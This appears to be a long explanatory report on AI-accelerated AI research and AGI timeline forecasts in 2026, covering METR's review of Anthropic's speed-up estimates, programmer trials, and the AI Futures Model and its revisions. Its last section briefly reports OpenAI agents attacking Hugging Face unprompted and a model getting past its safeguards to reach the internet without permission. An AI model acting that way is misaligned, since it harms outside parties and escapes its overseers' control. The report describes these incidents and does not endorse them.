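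METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to a staff survey on the use of models because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Anthropic's own account

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

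METR said that Anthropic's Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader of the public version might easily have imagined a figure of 1.2 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

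In September, Anthropic said that it saw no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is roughly consistent with METR's conclusion, because 80 per cent of a doubling is an AI contribution of a factor of 1.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. These estimates are too uncertain to show with confidence whether the true factor is above or below two.

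Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied to METR on the day of publication. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

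Such a report would be more useful with figures for each stage of model training than with another overall number. Those figures, which METR's public version lacks, would show whether AI speeds up the stages that limit progress or mostly the ones that were already quick. Anthropic's motives are mixed. It was preparing to go public that month, and rapid progress attracts investors, but evidence that AI is helping to build its own successors may also attract regulators.

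### Trials and surveys of programmers

A randomised trial can avoid the weakness of self-reports. In METR's first such trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This error, which is larger than the effect itself, is the main reason to distrust the Slack polls.

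METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, each paid $50 an hour. The raw results suggested a speed-up of 18 per cent for the returning group and 4 per cent for the newcomers, both with wide margins of error.

By then, many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, which distorted the trial. Suppose AI doubles the speed of five programmers and does nothing for another five. If the first five refuse to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, the trial finds no benefit. The trial also understates the benefit when participants leave out the tasks for which they most want AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up could be much higher for the missing people and tasks, and began to redesign the trial.

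These trials can't settle how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers in late 2026, because they tested older tools and maintaining open-source software is different work from training AI models. But they do show that workers can misjudge both how much AI affects their productivity and whether it helps or hinders them.

METR's *Featured Research* reports a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that the AI of early 2026 made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt even these estimates. The workers estimated value instead of speed, which probably lowered their answers, since a programmer who produces five times as much code may write some of it for features that nobody needs.

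### Research that AI leads

METR's interviewees said that most of Anthropic's research acceleration comes from AI working as an assistant while people still make all the important decisions. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. However, staff described early signs that this might change soon.

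In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led, so any errors they made would directly affect the figure.

thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it could be automated by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches one half in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Neither says how much faster research would go, because Claude may take the easiest work first and leave people with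 the parts that take longest.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The word "intern" is apt, because OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed without help only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, according to The Indian Express, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

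*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on something closer to a researcher's whole job, giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than the ones Anthropic had internally in October, but the result fits METR's account of where AI helps. An agent that does all the engineering can save a researcher weeks, but if its conclusions aren't good enough to publish, a researcher still has to interpret the experiments. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to interpret them better than the best human team, and a company could double its pace long before it had one.

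## Models that calculate an arrival date

If AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on how much more progress is needed and whether the pace keeps rising. Forecasters have built models to calculate both. The best-known early model, from 2020, assumed that people would do all the research. Later models assume that AI will do a growing share of it, which makes their dates much more sensitive to quantities that nobody has measured well.

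### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out when anyone could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, which is a low estimate because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹, a very high estimate. She placed estimates for training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain between these "anchors", and gave each anchor a weight.

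Cotra then projected hardware prices, algorithms and spending to estimate when someone could afford the computation. If the training needs a million times more computation than anyone can buy today, the gap is about 20 doublings. In round numbers, she assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed in about the same time, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Together these give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the wait would be about 15 years.

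Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the model's median date for AGI as 2053. It argues that the anchors, which seemed the strangest part, have held up well, while the ordinary trends did worse. Epoch AI has since estimated that better algorithms halve the computation a language model needs about every eight months. Using that rate in the example raises the total to 2.4 doublings a year and cuts the wait from 15 years to about eight, without changing any assumptions about brains.

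### When research feeds on itself

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at the same rate however capable AI became. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in 2023. In his model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as training runs get larger. The additional research improves algorithms and chips, so the next AI is more capable and takes over more tasks.

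Including feedback from AI self-improvement brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten now considers even 2043 rather late, although self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect when the article appeared. If so, most of the error in the 2053 forecast came from its inputs, not from leaving out the feedback. When John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, he could use Epoch's measurements of trends that earlier forecasters had to guess.

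The feedback itself can be written as one equation:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(*r* − 1)

Here *S* is the level of software, or how much AI performance a given amount of computation produces, and *k* is a constant. Once AI does the research, better software has two opposite effects on further progress. It supplies more and better researchers, but the easiest discoveries have already been made, so the next one takes more work. The exponent *r* measures the balance between these effects. When *r* is 1, they cancel and software grows at a steady rate.

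Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*r* − 1). If *r* is 1.2, this multiplier is 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| *r* | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 21 months | 10 years |
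| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

A modest difference in *r* determines whether ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, take three years or ten. With *r* at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 46 months. Real research would hit some limit before that, such as the time it takes to train a new model.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers write the exponent in slightly different ways, but the threshold is always 1. In later work on software feedback, Davidson used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. In the same month Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but said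 better data could change his mind.

METR's later finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is compatible with both. Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still add to the progress people make, and the pace can keep rising for a while as AI takes over more of the work. The equation describes what happens once AI does nearly all the research, and no company has reached that stage.

### The AI Futures Model

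Davidson's model treats research as a collection of tasks that AI gradually takes over. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) treats writing code and choosing what to try as separate research skills. It covers the path from present systems to superintelligence.

The central quantity is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI writes more of the code until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. After that, progress depends mainly on the computation available for experiments and on research taste, the skill of picking worthwhile ones. At each step, the model calculates how much AI is speeding up research and adds the resulting software gains to effective compute.

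Someone still has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. In the original version, which used METR's time horizons, the user chose a horizon long enough for AC, and the model calculated the effective compute at which AI would reach it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or double faster and faster.

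They therefore added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which a software test cannot. Kokotajlo and colleagues had pointed out in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it measures ability only indirectly.

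The authors prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

months until AC = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to AC, and *d* is the doubling time in months. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *d* at five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

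| Estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's own | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, his lower bound | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most, and it could in principle be measured. The lower bound comes from METR's second trial with programmers, and the fourfold figure comes from employees' opinions of their own work.

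The doubling time also depends on those opinions. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend. They argue that a constant bias in the surveys would have little effect on the estimated growth rate. But employees who read every week that AI is accelerating may well overestimate uplift more than they did a year ago.

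### Nineteen months of revisions

The authors have changed their dates often enough for news reports to describe them as both retreating and panicking. The milestones in the table differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Published | Full automation of coding | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | 2027 | Past human level in mid-2027, superintelligence by early 2028 |
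| December 2025 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Superintelligence in 2034, as the press reported it |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | SAR: Kokotajlo around the end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | – | SAR likely in 2027 (all authors), 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

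The first row, from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, describes a story, not a median forecast. The story's timing is close to what most of its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the numerical forecasts were in appendices, where few readers would have looked.

In December, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. AI Futures Project says this was largely because the new model predicted less of a speed-up before that point. The press reported the change as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, compared the old scenario's 2027 with the new forecast's early 2030s. This exaggerates the change because it compares a date from a story with a median estimate. The summary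 also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now a little longer still.

The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's larger set of tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

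The changes in August were small. The three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. They also began to simulate the training run needed before a new model can use better software, which lowered the estimated probability of a very fast takeoff. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, even though they had built the same model and shared its evidence.

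In February, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a model that estimates when AI research will be almost fully automated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It has fewer parameters and deliberately cautious assumptions, and its median date for 99 per cent automation was late 2032. Its simplicity makes it easier to see what drives the result. But it came out nine months before METR's findings at Anthropic, so its date is better taken as what a cautious forecaster believed early in the year.

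### Why a doubled pace moved the date so far

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast, with AI responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use in their November update. In August, they had considered this very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026.

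Early in *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to do a week and a half's work on algorithms in a week, a speed-up of 1.5. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the scenario's authors used their current model to reproduce its trend, which reaches a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027. If METR is right, real progress is now five months ahead of the scenario.

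A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 may sound small beside claims that staff are 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. She now works at METR, though she did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see its unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better software. If each supplies half of the growth, and AI speeds up only the software, then software must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
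2. Better software takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the output with the same computers therefore takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more labour every month. After several months, she guesses, the figure is about ten.

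Tenfold uplift here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Cotra concludes that if uplift keeps growing as AI improves, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The equal weights for labour and experiments in step 2 are a convenient assumption. If experiments matter more, the same doubling would require a much larger uplift than anyone has reported.

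### The methods behind the November dates

Lifland and colleagues calculated a date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
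| Employees' own estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software feedback sustains itself | some time in 2027 |

The earliest date is the median from many runs of the model with different settings, counting only runs in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4% of runs would reach that speed. In the typical remaining run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then quickly takes it the rest of the way. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the dates later, because the runs that meet both conditions grow more slowly than most of those that meet the first.

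The research-taste method leaves out the feedback and assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate. It calculates when AI's judgement would match that of the best human researchers. The July and September estimates differ only in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings.

The next method extrapolates from how much each point on the capabilities index multiplies uplift, which seems to be more than it used to be. If that factor keeps rising in a straight line and employees' estimates of uplift are right, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help 12 months ago, SAR arrives in July, because all the growth must have happened within a year.

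The two methods that use Anthropic's automation levels and its employees' estimates also ignore feedback, which would make their dates too late. If the employees exaggerated, the mid-2028 date would be too early. The authors can't say which error is larger.

These methods agree more closely than the surveys in earlier sections, but they are far from independent. Most rely on data from one company, and several use the same index or the same employees' opinions. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a stable forecast. In August, the authors were reassured that three methods agreed, but within three months Lifland's median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

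thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. The difference between him and the authors is smaller than the headlines suggest. "Likely in 2027" and "a bit less than even" could be 55 and 45 per cent.

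### Why the model missed

The authors call their explanation highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They considered both wrong settings and a wrong structure as possible causes. They think one of the most likely causes is how the model treats coding by AI that is close to but below the AC level.

That suspicion fits the history. The December 2025 model gave later dates than its predecessor largely because the authors had lowered the speed-up they expected before full automation of coding. METR now reports a large speed-up in that period. If the authors lowered it too far in December, part of the November change reverses that correction.

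Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised. thezvi reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. thezvi thinks forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration in public all along. This is a fair point, but those staff also had reasons to exaggerate, so waiting for outsiders to check their claims was defensible.

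The miss could also mean that METR's estimate of 1.7 is wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts the August model and gives a true speed-up of that size a 4 per cent chance. Suppose also that METR's estimate would come out this high with a probability of 0.8 if the speed-up is real and 0.15 if it isn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the speed-up is real from 4 per cent to only 18. The filtering method in effect sets it to 100 per cent, because it discards every run that doesn't match the estimate. The authors clearly don't trust the August model that much any more, and after a surprise of this size they shouldn't. But a forecaster who gives no weight to the model's main prediction about the present needs a reason to keep trusting its equations.

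### How much depends on the assumptions

Critics raised the problem of sensitivity long before November. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the forecasting model that accompanied the scenario in April 2025, and especially its use of curves that speed up by assumption. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of four months, the choice of curve has these effects:

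| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| 100 working years | 56 months | 31 months |

With the accelerating curve, making the requirement a hundred times stricter delays the arrival date by only nine months. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whatever the requirement, so choosing this curve largely determines the date before any data are used. Published trends can't yet show which curve is right, because the two differ little over the first few doublings.

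AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that its authors don't trust the model completely and that nobody should. Without a model, forecasters would have only "vibes", and the authors think using both works better. The model's website also lets anyone enter their own settings. These points support having a model, but they don't justify the particular curve. The move to uplift as the main anchor is a better answer, because the curve's shape then matters much less.

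Other settings are still very uncertain. One is how fast research would go if coding labour were unlimited but people still chose the experiments. The model's 90 per cent interval for this runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models like this one as severely as climate models, by challenging the core assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes.

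*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises an objection about bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, the previous section's formula for the overall speed-up, the scenario's extreme speed-ups require AI to take over every slow step. The AI Futures Model does include some bottlenecks, since research in it still needs computation for experiments and a training run before better software has any effect. It is hard to know whether the model leaves out others until something unexpected holds research up.

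The newest objection is to the dependence on METR's report. The curve behind the 1.9 is public, but there is much less public evidence for AI's 80 per cent share, and therefore for the 1.7. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the report alarming, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete and higher-quality evidence.

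Removing the 1.7 figure would weaken the case for the February 2027 date most, since the filtering uses nothing else. The research-taste method needs only the recent rate of progress. It estimates that AI will take about eight months to reach SAR, from November 2026 to July 2027. If the true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same progress would take 11 months, and AI would reach SAR in October 2027. With no acceleration, it would take 15 months, until February 2028.

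So the acceleration accounts for less of the early date than the argument about METR's report suggests. The belief that AI's research taste is already fairly close to that of the best people accounts for more. Public evidence for this belief is thin, and AI did poorly in the earlier sections' tests of its own research and evaluation designs. If its taste is well below a median researcher's, developing a Superhuman AI Researcher could take years even at double the pace.

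## Arguments that progress will stall or be slowed

Weak research taste could hold back AGI even if everything else improved quickly. Some people who expect later dates think language models lack abilities that more training won't supply. Others doubt that AI companies can keep adding computing power at the present rate, or that employers will adopt capable systems quickly. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have also begun to slow down on purpose.

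### Abilities that may be missing

Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to get better at work by doing it. New employees are rarely worth their wages in the first month, and they become valuable by learning how the firm works and which of their own mistakes to watch for. A language model can read notes about yesterday's work, but doing that work has not made it more skilled, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

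Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks this is why the largest American companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that the obstacle is the difficulty of getting ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not managers who are too set in their ways. In mid-2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn office work on the job as easily as people do, according to *why i dont think agi is right around the corner*, an online summary of one of his videos.

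Mowshowitz answers that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that solving problems this way can go far enough. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, and he argues that this would be pointless if they were close to a system that picked up such skills by itself.

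Both views may be right, but about different kinds of work. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a model to do one kind of task. If a million people need that task done, the cost is $10 per person, because every copy of the model has the skill. If only the 50 employees of one firm need it, the cost is $200,000 per person. Training in advance therefore makes much more sense for a common skill like using spreadsheets than for the local knowledge that makes an experienced employee useful.

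Results from 2026 have weakened the argument as it applies to short tasks. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed, as long as it kept its earlier reasoning. A long enough record of earlier reasoning can evidently substitute for learning over a few hours. It is much less clear whether it can do so over months, and in the long poker contest some models played worse with a lasting memory. By then Patel had softened his position a little. He expected continual learning to improve gradually rather than in a single breakthrough, and AGI to follow within a decade or two.

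In 2026, Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about such questions, reviewed attempts to test AI on longer and messier work. They include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. He considers these odd experiments the best measurements available. He also considers the gap between AI performance on tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

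A related complaint is that models need far too many examples to learn, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, models should do well on tests that resemble their training and fail on jobs that don't. Astra's results are evidence against the strong version of this claim, unless it was trained on similar puzzles.

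Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, told the same podcast a month earlier that AGI was still a decade away. He called the remaining problems tractable but difficult, so he was predicting slow progress rather than a halt. Part of his outlook changed quickly, and in January 2026 he wrote that coding agents had gone from doing about a fifth of his programming to about four-fifths within weeks. That brings an Automated Coder closer, but it is little evidence about whether AI can learn on the job.

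Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of AI, thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. One reply is that most of what a child sees is repetition, and children blind from birth still grow up to reason normally.

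LeCun's specific predictions have done badly. In 2022 he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. His argument is stronger for physical tasks, since describing a push is easier than loading a dishwasher. It therefore supports a late date more strongly for HLMI, which includes physical tasks, than for the LEAP panel's AGI, which doesn't.

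Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect human-level AI to arrive late should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects without help, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic put the share of research led by Claude at 26 per cent in August, which is about halfway to the second threshold if the two measures are comparable.

### Chips, power, data and money

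More training might supply some of the missing abilities, but only if companies can get enough computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. It thought that growth could continue until 2030, when a run might use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Electricity looked like the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips. Epoch considered it feasible for sites to draw one to five gigawatts by 2030, the output of one to five large nuclear reactors.

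Money may run short soon afterwards. Epoch also estimated that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and $1.1 trillion in 2035. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Leading AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than 2.4-fold a year, so cost won't necessarily limit training runs while that continues.

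To see how slower growth would affect when AGI arrives, suppose that in January 2027 it is 14 doublings of effective compute away. Suppose also that physical compute doubles twice a year and better algorithms add another 1.5 doublings a year. The table shows what happens if growth changes at the start of 2029, when seven doublings remain.

| From January 2029 | Doublings a year | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
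| Nothing changes | 3.5 | January 2031 |
| Physical computation doubles once a year | 2.5 | October 2031 |
| Physical computation stops growing | 1.5 | September 2033 |
| It stops, and algorithms improve half as fast | 0.75 | May 2038 |

The last row matters because researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage would probably slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in computation. A milestone only seven doublings away would arrive before these limits had any effect. Physical limits are therefore a poor argument against a forecast of 2027 or 2028, but a good reason to expect a long wait if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030. Patel similarly thinks that growth in training computation can't continue past the end of the decade, and that progress will then depend mostly on algorithms.

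Training data could run out sooner. In 2024 Epoch estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that language models would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. If the shortage were already serious, models should have stopped getting better at predicting text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such a long flat period at OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, followed by renewed improvement from GPT-5.3.

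Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives these figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The right-hand column converts it into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
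| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that solved open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki attributes the steep gain in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what the next range of scores will bring. This uncertainty makes it hard to defend either the claim that a particular ability can't come from the present method or the promise that continual learning will be next.

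OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, so those tests can't show whether ordinary text is running short. Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model's prediction score must eventually level off. Pachocki expects small gains near that limit to bring large gains in ability. If he is right, the score would level off whether or not progress in ability had stalled.

### When ability outruns use

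In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even with enough computation and data, a capable system may have little effect for years. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Different limits apply to how fast each can happen, and they expect the effects on the economy to take decades, as electricity's did.

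They also argue that some abilities come only from use. Their example is a program that American hospitals bought from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. Better reasoning would not have revealed this before anyone tried the program on patients, and a hospital can't safely run such trials a thousand times faster.

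AI companies can reply that they already have hundreds of millions of users and that software mistakes usually show up within minutes. They also get quick results from their own research, without waiting for customers. The need for experience therefore delays AGI much more under some definitions than under others.

| Definition | Does slow adoption delay it? | Does the need for real-world experience delay it? |
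|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher | No | A little, since feedback comes from inside the company |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | No |
| LEAP panel's AGI | Only until the system goes on sale | Yes, in occupations such as medicine |
| HLMI and full automation of labour, as AI Impacts asks about them | No, because the questions concern feasibility | Yes |
| Measurable change in jobs or productivity | Yes | Yes |

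A Superhuman AI Researcher might ease some of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It could design better trials and simulators, but it couldn't complete a five-year study of a drug's side effects in a month.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to slow development. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the leading companies to racing drivers under a caution flag. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet leading models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. The lull ended two weeks later, when OpenAI released Astra.

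In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government help, and coordinating with authoritarian states. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability.

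Later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 November announcement that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. UA.News adds that smaller experiments continue, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

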